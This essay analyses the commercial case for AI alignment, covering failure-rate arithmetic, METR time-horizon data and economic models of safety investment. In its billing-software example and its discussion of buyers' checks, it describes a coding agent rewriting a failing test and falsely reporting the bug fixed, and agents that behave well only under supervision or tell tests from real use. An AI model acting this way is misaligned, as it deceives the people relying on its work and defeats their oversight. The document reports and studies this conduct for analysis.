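# The business case for AI alignment: whether misaligned systems sell badly and whether customers tolerate less as AI grows more capable

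## The claim that misaligned AI sells badly

Supporters of the business case for AI alignment argue that companies that neglect alignment would lose sales, because a system that does something other than what its buyer wants is a bad product, and a worse one the more powerful it is. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developer and users intend, within the limits they set. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large AI models and sell access to them, increasingly as agents that take actions, such as running code or sending messages, instead of only answering. The business case responds to a long-standing worry that companies racing to sell powerful systems will neglect alignment.

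The argument packs together three claims:

1. Misaligned behaviour lowers what a product is worth to its buyer.
2. The tolerated failure rate, meaning the highest failure rate at which a customer still gains from using a system, falls as systems grow more capable.
3. Developers will therefore make safer systems.

The first two claims are about buyers and the third is about sellers, so a person can accept the first two and still expect developers to sell misaligned systems at a profit. How plausible the claims are depends largely on what "misaligned" means.

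### A failing test

A loose definition of misalignment can settle in advance whether misaligned AI sells badly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" as the working definition of alignment behind much current research, since scientists do not yet know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three uses of the word. In the first, a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks people give it, so any shortfall in competence counts as misalignment. In the second, a system is misaligned if it contributes to harmful social trends, even when it works exactly as its designers wished. The third concerns advanced systems that pursue their own goals and escape human control.

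If misalignment means unreliability at tasks, claim 1 is true almost by definition, because a product that works worse is worth less. The claim needs evidence only if misalignment means, more narrowly, that a system pursues something its developer and users did not intend, for instance by deceiving its user or exceeding its permissions to finish a task.

In the Google DeepMind document *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make the distinctions that the narrower sense requires. In misuse, a person instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm unknowingly. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include even a bias instilled by training.

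Suppose a company's billing software has a function that calculates invoice totals, and a test (a short program that checks the function's answers) is failing. An engineer tells a coding agent to fix it.

The agent may misread how discounts work and change the wrong line. The test then still fails, or passes while something else breaks. This is an honest error. Pinter (2026) draws the same boundary in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, an economic model from the Bank for International Settlements. He classes a failed debugging attempt as unsuccessful useful work rather than as diverting the owner's resources to something else.

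Or the agent may leave the function alone, rewrite the test so that it accepts the wrong total, and report the bug as fixed. This is misalignment. It arises because developers often train coding agents by rewarding them when tests pass, and a passing test only approximates a correct repair. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that training then reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the reward, including behaviour that defeats its purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking. Known forms include modifying or deleting tests, writing code that handles only the inputs the test uses, and exiting early with a success signal.

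In a case of misuse, an employee tells the agent to divert a few cents from every invoice into a private account, using the repair as cover. The agent does what its user asked, and the bad intent is the employee's.

These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. If the test was out of date, changing it may be the correct repair, and an agent that changes it and tells the engineer has done its job. What the engineer wanted and whether the agent disclosed the edit are better guides than the edit alone. But the commercial difference between the first two cases is large. An honest error usually leaves a failing test, which the engineer sees within seconds. If the agent rewrites the test so that it passes, the engineer may not discover the problem until customers dispute their invoices months later, and may never discover it at all.

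### Capability, reliability and predictability

Capability is how difficult a task a system can complete at its best. Reliability is how consistently it performs across repeated runs and changed conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of many runs that succeed, and its overall consistency as the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts at every task scores 0, while one that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half scores 1. Both have an average success rate of 50 per cent, but a manager can build a workflow around the second by giving it only the tasks it can do.

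That assumes the manager knows which tasks those are. Predictability is how well a user, or the system itself, can tell in advance when the system will fail. If an agent is 80 per cent confident in each of a set of answers, about 80 per cent of them should be right, so that a user can decide which ones to check. Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one part of reliability, but buyers have reason to care about it separately because a failure they see coming does them much less harm.

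None of these properties amounts to alignment, and Rabanser and colleagues exclude value alignment from their scope. An agent that rewrites the test every time is perfectly consistent, and an engineer who knows the habit can predict it. So evidence that customers punish erratic products is only indirect evidence of how they respond to misaligned ones.

### Who makes the argument

Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder of Anthropic, made this claim in a talk at Stanford's business school in spring 2026. Asked how a safety company copes with having to earn revenue, she said that businesses do not want models that hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) or produce harmful outputs, that they avoid "unpredictable or unreliable" technology, and that "it's actually really good for business to be safe" (transcript in McDowell, 2026). Anthropic sells the Claude models, mostly to businesses, so she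 was also describing its sales pitch. Hallucination, her first example, is often a mistake rather than a sign of misalignment. It supports the claim that unreliable AI sells badly, which few people dispute. Extending that claim to misaligned AI depends on using "safe" broadly enough to cover both reliability and alignment.

Amodei also said that safety and sales coincided completely only "until pretty recently". Capabilities now grow so fast, she said, that customers want new models before Anthropic understands the risks. Her example was the company's decision to hold back a model that customers wanted but that could help with cyberattacks. This shows customer demand conflicting with caution as capability rises, but it does not refute claim 2, because many victims of such attacks would not have been the model's buyers.

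Anthropic's leaders have described safety as both a commercial advantage and a commercial burden. In *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, co-founder Jack Clark described the company's essential bet as showing in business "that a safer technology makes more money". In the same profile, chief executive Dario Amodei compared the industry to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by acting selfishly but all end up worse off. Amodei held back the first Claude chatbot in 2022, some three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Perrigo judged that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei found commercial pressure harder to bear because "we have all this safety stuff we do". Clark's bet and Amodei's complaint can both be right if only some safety work is profitable.

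Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most ambitious version of this argument in 2023. He wrote that a developer could hardly deploy a future model across the whole economy without being able to ensure that it would not break the law, so alignment might become the binding constraint on selling powerful AI. Existing training methods rely on people judging a model's outputs, and people cannot judge a hundred thousand lines of code they do not understand. He argued that even a company that cared only about winning the AI race should therefore invest much more in alignment.

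Aschenbrenner relied less on customers than on governments, the press, employees and company boards. He expected them all to block a system they thought dangerous. This differs from a market in which buyers choose the better product. It also depends on what people believe about a system's risk, as he acknowledged, so a misaligned model with a good reputation could still avoid being blocked. He now has a large financial stake in AI through his investment fund, Situational Awareness, which he founded after making the argument. According to *What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, the fund recently invested $400 million to remove a bottleneck in chip production.

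Investors in safety products make a similar claim. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston compares AI safety with cybersecurity, a $300 billion-a-year industry that lets companies do business online with some confidence. He runs a fund that invests in safety start-ups, so he profits if he is right. But he concedes that profit alone is unlikely to solve the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems. AE Studio, which does alignment research itself, is less guarded in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, which presents such research to policymakers and investors as a likely source of competitive advantage.

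### Alignment windfalls

The most careful supporters do not assume that alignment is always profitable. They start from the alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system aligned. In 2024, people at Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, proposed the term "alignment windfall" for the opposite case, an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful future AI and to improve its own profits within three to twelve months.

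One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones they prefer. This is expensive, but it makes the chatbot more useful and less likely to say something appalling. Another is Elicit's own design, which splits a research question into small steps that a user can inspect. Researchers stake their reputations on the answers, so transparency is part of what they pay for. Elicit has an obvious interest in presenting its product as an example to others, but its staff also listed alignment taxes that remain. A developer who cares only about performance under familiar conditions has no need to check whether a model that behaves well in training will behave badly later. And a system that gathers resources or influence for itself may earn more in the short run.

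Supporters therefore turn claim 3 into a programme of finding the windfalls and using law and public opinion to create more of them. The strongest objection comes from people inside the field. *What just happened?* argues that much of the alignment work that paid, above all human feedback, was profitable because it made models more useful. It also argues that ChatGPT, which grew out of such work, brought many billions of dollars into the race to build more powerful systems. On this account, alignment work did produce a windfall, but the windfall went largely to making systems more capable.

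A reply to *The case for a negative alignment tax* distinguishes two meanings of "tax". One is how much alignment work reduces or increases the usefulness of AI in general, and the other is how much harder it is to build a safe transformative system than a dangerous one. Alignment work can make AI more useful overall even if a safe transformative system remains much harder to build, so a company could gain all the available benefits of alignment and still face that difficulty later.

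### How buyers can be right and sellers still fail them

If both claims about buyers are true, the company in the billing software example would pay more for an agent that does not cheat, because the rewritten test costs it money. It would also tolerate fewer such incidents as it gave the agent larger jobs. The developer would hear the complaints and train the next version until they stopped.

The complaints might stop because the agent no longer cheats, or because it cheats in ways the engineers do not notice. Soon after Aschenbrenner wrote, doubters replied that commercial pressure rewards a system that appears to do what users want, and that users cannot pay extra for a difference they cannot see. No customer would return the system that Shah and colleagues give as their example of misalignment, whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though it has the information that they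 are wrong.

The doubters also reply that the worst harms fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller, which economists call an externality. If the wrong totals overcharge thousands of strangers by a few cents each, the company that owns the software may lose nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have weaker reasons to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer can lose market share by doing extra testing before a release. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) makes the same point about deceptive marketing and disinformation, whose harms usually fall on the public. In Pinter's model, an agent that diverts computing capacity deprives its owner of income, which is claim 1, but each investor in AI capacity treats the risk of an economy-wide loss as outside its control.

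Buyers can also protect themselves without the developer's help. The billing company can forbid the agent to touch test files, have an engineer review every change, or keep the agent away from live systems. These measures may greatly reduce harm, but they don't change the model, which could still harm a customer who takes fewer precautions. Some improvements that buyers would pay for could also make the rarer danger worse. Jha and colleagues point out that people worried about loss of control may object to reducing hallucinations without other safeguards, since that makes a system more competent regardless of its goals.

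### What would count as evidence

The best test of claim 1 is to compare products that are equally capable and reliable but differ in how often they do something their users didn't intend. If customers who learn of the difference pay less for the worse product, use it less or leave, that supports the claim. If they keep choosing an agent after learning that it gets tests to pass in ways they didn't intend, that counts against it. If customers leave because an agent's honest fixes keep breaking, that is evidence only about reliability.

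Testing claim 2 requires tracking how customers' tolerance changes. The claim would gain support if buyers demanded lower failure rates, or added approvals and checks, as they moved agents from small tasks to large ones. It would lose support if buyers gave agents more freedom without a drop in failure rates, unless failures had also become easier to catch or undo. Tolerance could also fall because of competition. If one vendor's agent improves, customers will tolerate less from every vendor, however powerful the systems are.

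Claim 3 is the hardest to test because the important evidence concerns faults that customers do not see. If a developer removed such a fault at real expense, with no law requiring it, and won business as a result, that would be good evidence for the claim. Good evidence against it would be rising sales of systems that their developers know to be misaligned, or a pattern in which visible faults disappear and hidden ones persist. Anthropic's spending on alignment cannot by itself show that the market demanded it, because the founders say they started the company out of concern for safety and so might pay for work that no customer had asked for.

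## How high a failure rate a buyer can accept

Whether customers tolerate fewer failures as systems grow more capable depends on what a failure costs them compared with what a success earns. Suppose a task done properly is worth V dollars to the buyer, after paying for the system, and a failure costs L dollars. If the system fails on a share q of its attempts, the average attempt earns (1 − q)V − qL. That is more than zero only while

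q < V/(V + L).

The right-hand side is the tolerated failure rate, which varies widely, as some invented but plausible figures show. If a good email draft is worth $5 and a bad one wastes $5 of the user's time, the buyer gains as long as fewer than half the drafts are bad. If a contract is worth $500 but a missing clause could cost $50,000, the buyer can accept a failure rate of about 1 per cent. If an agent that alters a company's live customer database saves $2,000 of an engineer's time but risks $2 million of damage, the tolerated rate is about 0.1 per cent.

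The failure rate a buyer can accept depends only on the ratio of L to V, so it falls only if L grows faster than V. Between the email and the contract, V rises a hundredfold and L ten-thousandfold. If both had risen a hundredfold, the buyer of the contract could still accept a failure rate of 50 per cent. A buyer can also tolerate more failures by reducing L. If the company keeps a copy of its database and can undo a bad change for $500, it gains from using the agent as long as fewer than 80 per cent of attempts fail.

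The formula does not include capability, so a stronger model that drafts the same email faces the same threshold. Claim 2 therefore holds only to the extent that buyers give stronger systems work with a higher ratio of L to V. They often have reason to, since an agent that can run a database can also destroy it. But failure causes little loss in some very difficult work. If a computer can check a mathematical proof, a wrong one causes almost no loss, and a mathematician can accept hundreds of them for one that works.

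The threshold also assumes that the task would otherwise go undone. If an employee or a rival agent would earn the buyer G dollars on it, the tolerated rate falls to (V − G)/(V + L). If a lawyer would net the buyer $400 on each contract, the 1 per cent above becomes 0.2 per cent. Competition between vendors lowers the tolerated rate in the same way.

Honest errors and misaligned acts both count towards q, but their L can differ greatly. In the billing example, an honest error wastes a few minutes of the engineer's time, while a rewritten test can lead to months of disputed invoices. A buyer who knew both rates should tolerate far fewer misaligned acts than honest errors. But L covers only the buyer's own losses, so harm to others lowers the tolerated rate only if someone makes the buyer pay for it.

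### Checking the work

A buyer can also check the work before relying on it. A check that catches every failure in time saves qL on average, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than qL. Suppose the contract agent fails on 5 per cent of its drafts, five times the tolerated rate. The expected loss is $2,500 a contract, so a $200 review by a lawyer is worthwhile. With the review, the buyer gains $275 a contract on average, and would break even if 60 per cent of the drafts were bad.

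A cheap and perfect check raises the tolerated failure rate from 1 per cent to 60 per cent, even if the agent doesn't improve. But real reviewers miss things. If the lawyer catches nine bad drafts in ten, the tolerated rate is about 5.5 per cent, and if the lawyer catches half, it is about 1.2 per cent, hardly better than with no review. Misalignment costs the buyer most by lowering the share of failures that reviewers catch, because a misaligned agent can make bad work look good.

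Buyers can also stop checking an agent's work as the agent improves. Once the contract agent fails on fewer than 0.4 per cent of drafts, even a perfect $200 review costs more than it saves. A sensible buyer then drops the review, and no one checks for the rarer failures that remain.

Checking may get more expensive as work gets harder to judge. A program can test a piece of code in seconds, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people in ordinary workplaces might not agree on whether a finished task was done well. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, its own researchers had to score the designs and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a reviewer has to redo most of the work to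 judge it, checking costs the buyer about as much as the agent saves.

The same article attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to training on problems whose solutions a computer can check. This counts against claim 2, because it means capability has grown fastest in fields where checking is easy and buyers can accept a high failure rate. The claim is more plausible for work such as choosing a research direction, where a mistake may take months to show.

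### Long tasks

More capable agents also take on longer tasks, and small error rates compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). To complete it 90 per cent of the time, the agent must get about 99.9 per cent of steps right. This arithmetic assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never recovers from an error, so it underestimates the success rate of an agent that notices its mistakes.

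METR measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the task length at which that curve falls to 50 per cent. Task length here indicates difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR also re-scores runs in which it finds that an agent gamed the test, so the horizons mostly measure capability and reliability, though some failures reflect misalignment.

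A time horizon measured at a 50% success rate is of little use to the buyer of contracts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. It had too few tasks to measure 95% horizons with any confidence.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far into the task it is. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes one task half the time completes a task twice as long a quarter of the time. The horizon for a success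 rate *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes. Ord's explanation was that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and failing any of them can mean failing the whole task.

Recent AI systems do worse at 80% reliability than Ord's half-life model predicts. In March, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at a little over an hour, against a predicted time of almost four hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic system, comes closer to the model's prediction. Its 50% horizon was about 16 hours, as the AI critic Gary Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, against a predicted 5.2. METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable. In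 the fits in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), nine of ten leading systems have an 80% horizon at most a quarter as long as their 50% horizon, while the half-life model predicts nearly a third.

Some of the shortfall may come from the way METR fits its curve. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve, pushing the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down. When METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 as though the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours, still short of the 2.9 hours that Ord's model would give.

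The 80% figures are uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) got 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length and 5 minutes for a task picked at random, which may be much harder than average. A buyer who cannot tell hard tasks from easy ones in advance should care about the second figure. A statistician who works with METR agreed with Moss about that, but his model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

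### What happens at 99 per cent

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up his assumption that agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task. Hamilton (2026) had refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on, and found that it fell for every model and fell faster for people. Ord concluded that if agents fail disproportionately early, they do worse on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, and their 99% horizon is even shorter than that rate implies.

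The table applies both models to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The last column uses a shape parameter of 0.6, because Ord says the estimates for AI models cluster around that value. A value of 1 would mean a constant failure rate.

| Example | Success rate needed | Longest task with a constant failure rate | Longest task with a falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email draft | 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
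| Contract | 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Live database | 99.9% | 52 seconds | Under 1 second |

On either model, a buyer could trust this agent with any email but could not hand it a whole contract unchecked. The exact figures deserve little trust, because Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, yet Ord calculates that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. Marcus argues for the doubters that a chart of 50% success does not address reliable performance at all.

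Zhao has since shown that Hamilton's evidence cannot establish a falling failure rate. Suppose some tasks are easy and others hard, and an agent's chance of failing per minute is constant on each. The agent fails most of the hard tasks even when they are short, so its successes on long tasks come mainly from the easy ones. The pooled success curve then flattens out, even though the agent's failure rate never falls during any task. Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate the two explanations, and Zhao found no sign of a falling rate in them. For some leading models, the runs suggested a rising rate, but that result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

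A better test is to vary the length of the same kind of task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this over 10,664 runs and found that a constant chance of failure per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, which restores some support for Ord's original idea. In the others, success tended to hold up until the task reached a certain length and then drop sharply. A buyer whose agent fails this way would learn little about the danger from its record on shorter jobs.

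Progress complicates claim 2 further. METR's 50% horizon has recently doubled about every four months, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If they do, an agent that completes a task half the time today would complete it 99% of the time in about two years under the half-life model, or in a little under three and a half years with the falling failure rate. The failure rate on any fixed job would then eventually drop below what the buyer can accept. Buyers would keep pressing for fewer failures only if they kept moving agents to longer or more dangerous work.

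Models may perform well below these projections on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used company data to estimate the length of internal task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the gap with METR's figure of 4 hours arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and specialists can be much faster.

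### Failures a buyer can see coming

Agents' failures tend to cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same clustering across models. According to Zhao, 83 per cent of their sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 per cent expected if runs had failed independently.

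A buyer can accept a higher failure rate when the failures are clustered in tasks the buyer can recognise in advance. Suppose each success earns $100 (V), each failure loses $1,000 (L), and there are 100 tasks. One agent would fail on 10 of them, but the manager knows which and gives those to someone else, so the agent earns $9,000 on the other 90. A second agent fails on only 5, but nobody knows which in advance, so it earns $9,500 and loses $5,000, for a net $4,500. The first agent is worth twice as much to the buyer, even though its failure rate across all 100 tasks is twice as high. To match it, the second agent would have to fail on fewer than one task in 100.

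Without the manager's knowledge, the first agent would lose $1,000 overall, because it fails 10 per cent of tasks and the buyer can tolerate only 9.1 per cent. Imperfect warnings still help. If the manager withholds 20 tasks, including 8 of the 10 that the agent would fail, the agent earns $5,800 on the remaining 80, still more than its rival.

METR can find the clusters because it runs each task several times. A company's next task is usually new, so a manager has to judge which earlier tasks it resembles or rely on the agent to say when it is unsure. Both methods work best on honest errors. If a misaligned agent behaves well only while people are checking its work, its record under supervision will lead the manager to trust it with the tasks on which it does the most damage.

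## Economic models of whether sellers invest in safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies to AI companies an older economic theory of when sellers invest in safety. In this theory, buyers who know how safe a product is will pay more for a safer one or refuse to buy a dangerous one. A company that sells dangerous products also damages its reputation and risks lawsuits and regulation. If markets work well and everyone knows the risks, companies should invest as much in safety as is best for society.

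Suppose 1,000 companies use the same coding agent on their billing software, and its tendency to rewrite failing tests costs each of them $50,000 a year in disputed invoices. Each company would pay up to $50,000 more a year for an agent that didn't do this, or up to $50 million in total. If fixing the problem costs the developer $20 million a year, the developer will fix it, and both the developer and its customers can gain. This is the simplest version of the business case for alignment, and it is sound if its assumptions hold.

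Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought that AI companies had weaker incentives of this kind than companies in other industries. They mostly assumed that companies care only about profit. They called this a kind of worst case, because the people who run AI companies also care whether their products hurt people.

### What buyers cannot see

The billing companies won't pay extra for a safer agent if they can't tell which one rewrites tests. Askell and colleagues compared AI with aviation software, whose safety consumers cannot evaluate. Buyers could wait to see which products cause accidents, but some of the damage may then be irreversible. A developer can also overestimate how safe its own product is, and it will then spend too little on safety even if its customers would pay for more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) adds that developers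 know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, but leave much of this undisclosed.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) simulates a market in which buyers cannot tell good AI systems from bad ones before paying. Some bad systems are as accurate as good ones in outside testing, so accuracy scores do not identify them. Good systems can disappear from such a market. If a good system is worth $100 to its buyer, a bad one costs its buyer $50, and 40 per cent of systems are bad, then a system picked at random is worth $40 on average. A developer that needs $60 to make a good system cannot sell it at a profit.

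Buyers in the simulation learn a system's quality by using it, but the market is so large that this does not help with their next purchase. This assumption fits a market of many obscure sellers better than one where businesses buy repeatedly from a few large developers. Repeat buyers should learn which agents often make errors, though they may never learn which ones hide them well.

Some doubters expect alignment to sell about as well as ethical labels do. Certification doesn't change how coffee tastes, so shoppers have no selfish reason to pay more for it. Supporters reply that an aligned AI, unlike certified coffee, benefits its buyer personally. This is true of a billing agent, since a company that buys an honest one avoids billing disputes.

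The reply still depends on buyers being able to tell which agent is honest. Supporters say few buyers need to check for themselves, because a regulator or a government testing institute could do it for everyone. But the institute would need good tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

### Harm the seller does not pay for

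Alignment becomes more like an ethical label when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose each company's rewritten tests cost $50,000 a year, and $45,000 of that falls on strangers who never notice that they paid too much. The 1,000 companies together would then pay at most $5 million a year for an honest agent. The developer would not spend $20 million to supply one, even though it would prevent $50 million of harm.

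Askell and colleagues illustrate such externalities with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake fault that could have injured pedestrians as well as buyers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of people misusing AI to make sexual images of others without their consent.

Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for a company without enough assets to compensate its victims in full. For example, a developer worth $10 billion might have a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. Removing that risk would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its owners would save just $100 million in expected losses and would refuse to spend $300 million on removing the risk.

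An opposing effect is that safety spending costs the owners less if a disaster would bankrupt the developer anyway, because some of that money would otherwise have gone to victims. But the discount is only as large as the chance of the disaster. If that chance is 1 per cent, each dollar of safety spending still costs the owners 99 cents. So the incentive to prevent harm is weakest for rare and enormous disasters, which include the worst outcomes people fear from misaligned AI.

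### A developer and its deployers

Many companies that buy access to a model are deployers, which build it into their own services. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market with one developer and several competing deployers. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The economic model covers faults that more training data can reduce, such as bad advice, toxic language and help with misconduct. Some of these are alignment failures, but many are closer to ordinary unreliability, and the paper does not model systems that conceal what they are doing.

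Events happen in four stages:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using it.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers compete by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone maximises profit and anticipates the later stages, so Tsoy solves the model from the last stage backwards. A deployer's cost per unit sold is

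a + b/n^β

where n is the total amount of safety training, from the developer and the deployer together. A unit of the developer's training counts for less, because it suits each deployer's task less closely. Even a perfectly trained model would leave the cost a. The term b/n^β is the expected loss from accidents that more training could prevent. It grows with the stakes, b, and shrinks as n rises. The larger β is, the faster training reduces accidents.

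A unit of training costs the deployer λ, and A measures how much its profit falls when its unit cost rises. The deployer adds training until one more unit would save no more than it costs, which happens when βbA/n^(β+1) = λ. Solving for n gives

n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

If the developer has already supplied this much, the deployer adds nothing. Otherwise the deployer makes up the difference.

### When the stakes rise

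Tsoy finds that safety investment rises with the stakes, as supporters of the business case would expect. The paper does not work out whether it rises fast enough to keep losses down, but we can calculate this from the formula. When β = 1, doubling the training halves the accident rate, and the formula becomes n = √(bA/λ). If the loss per accident, b, quadruples, the total amount of training doubles and the accident rate halves, so the expected loss doubles.

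Suppose a travel agency's chatbot causes an accident in 2 per cent of bookings and each accident costs $100, so the expected loss is $2 a booking. If the cost of an accident rises to $400, extra training cuts the rate to 1 per cent, but the expected loss still rises to $4. The expected loss rises with the cost of an accident for any positive β. With β = 3, quadrupling that cost leads to about 65 per cent fewer accidents but an expected loss about 41 per cent higher.

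The tolerated failure rate can fall faster than that. If L quadruples while V stays the same, and L was already much larger than V, a buyer can accept only about a quarter as many failures as before, but with β = 1 the market supplies a system that still fails half as often as before. Claim 2 can therefore be true, and developers and deployers can respond to it, without the product becoming safe enough for the new work. Tsoy's approximations assume that b is small compared with the deployers' margins, so the formula is more reliable for moderate stakes than for very large ones.

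The additional training also comes entirely from the deployers, as long as they were already doing some. They would bring the total up to the same level whatever the developer did, so the developer's training only saves them the cost of doing it themselves, and that saving does not depend on b. If the developer supplied 20 of the 100 units of safety training, it still supplies 20 when the total rises to 200, and the travel agency's own training goes from 80 units to 180. This weakens the case for claim 3, because here the buyers mostly protect themselves.

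### Competition and bargaining

Tsoy finds that competition leads deployers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. For example, a travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The agency gains from that business, but much of its gain is a loss to its rivals rather than added profit for the industry.

Tsoy measures how similar the deployers' products are on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). Under the formulas, with β = 1 and five deployers whose products score 0.5, each product gets about 53 per cent more safety training than would maximise industry profit. This is still about 3 per cent below the level that would be best for the companies and their customers together, even before counting the harm that accidents do to customers. With eight or more such deployers, training exceeds that level.

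Adding competitors can nevertheless make each product less safe. In the same example, going from two deployers to five reduces the safety training behind each product by about 17 per cent, because each deployer has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. The model therefore only partly supports the argument that competition improves safety, even though rivalry gives each deployer a reason to be safer than the others.

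The developer underinvests in safety training because the training benefits every deployer, while the fees it negotiates leave part of that benefit with the deployers. Suppose the developer charges a subscription that gives it half the gains from each deal, and its contribution to safety grows with the square root of the training it does. As long as the deployers also do some training, the developer then does about a quarter of the safety training that would maximise industry profit. The deployers would collectively gain by paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately and no one arranges the payment. The developer invests even less if it charges by usage instead of by subscription.

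In Tsoy's model, this underinvestment often makes safety more expensive without making products less safe, because deployers make up the shortfall, each paying for work that the developer could have done once for all of them. But that works only for faults that a deployer can find and train away. A travel agency can teach its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it would struggle to find and remove a tendency to deceive that appears only when no one is checking. If a fault costs the deployer nothing, because it goes unnoticed or hurts only strangers, then b is zero for that fault and the formula predicts that the deployer will invest nothing in fixing it.

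Tsoy's main model also leaves out some reasons for a developer to invest in safety. Accidents do not damage the developer's reputation or expose it to lawsuits, whereas Anthropic and its rivals have reputations to protect. The model has only one developer, although an appendix suggests that adding others would lower fees and leave safety investment unchanged. Other assumptions make the business case look stronger. Safety training never makes the AI less useful, and the analysis excludes catastrophic risks, which are the hardest for a market to price.

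### Audits, fines and subsidies

The effect of a policy in Tsoy's model depends on who is doing the safety training.

| Policy | If deployers do some of the training | If the developer does all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for finished products | Safety rises if the minimum is above the current level | Safety rises if the minimum is above the current level |
| Audits that require a minimum from the developer | Deployers cut back, so safety rises only if the developer's part exceeds the current total | Safety rises if the minimum is above the current level |
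| Larger fines for accidents | Deployers add training | The developer adds training |
| Subsidy for deployers' training | Safety rises | No effect unless deployers start to invest |
| Subsidy for the developer's training | The developer replaces deployers' training, with no rise in safety unless it takes over entirely | Safety rises |

A moderate audit of the developer can be worthwhile even when it does not make products safer, because the developer can train the model once instead of leaving every deployer to do it. But strict audits and large fines reduce profits, and if the rules are too demanding, deployers may give up on AI and the developer may leave the market. Subsidies avoid these problems, but the public pays for them. Fines also have diminishing returns. They work by raising b, and when β = 1, accidents must become four times as costly to double the amount of safety training.

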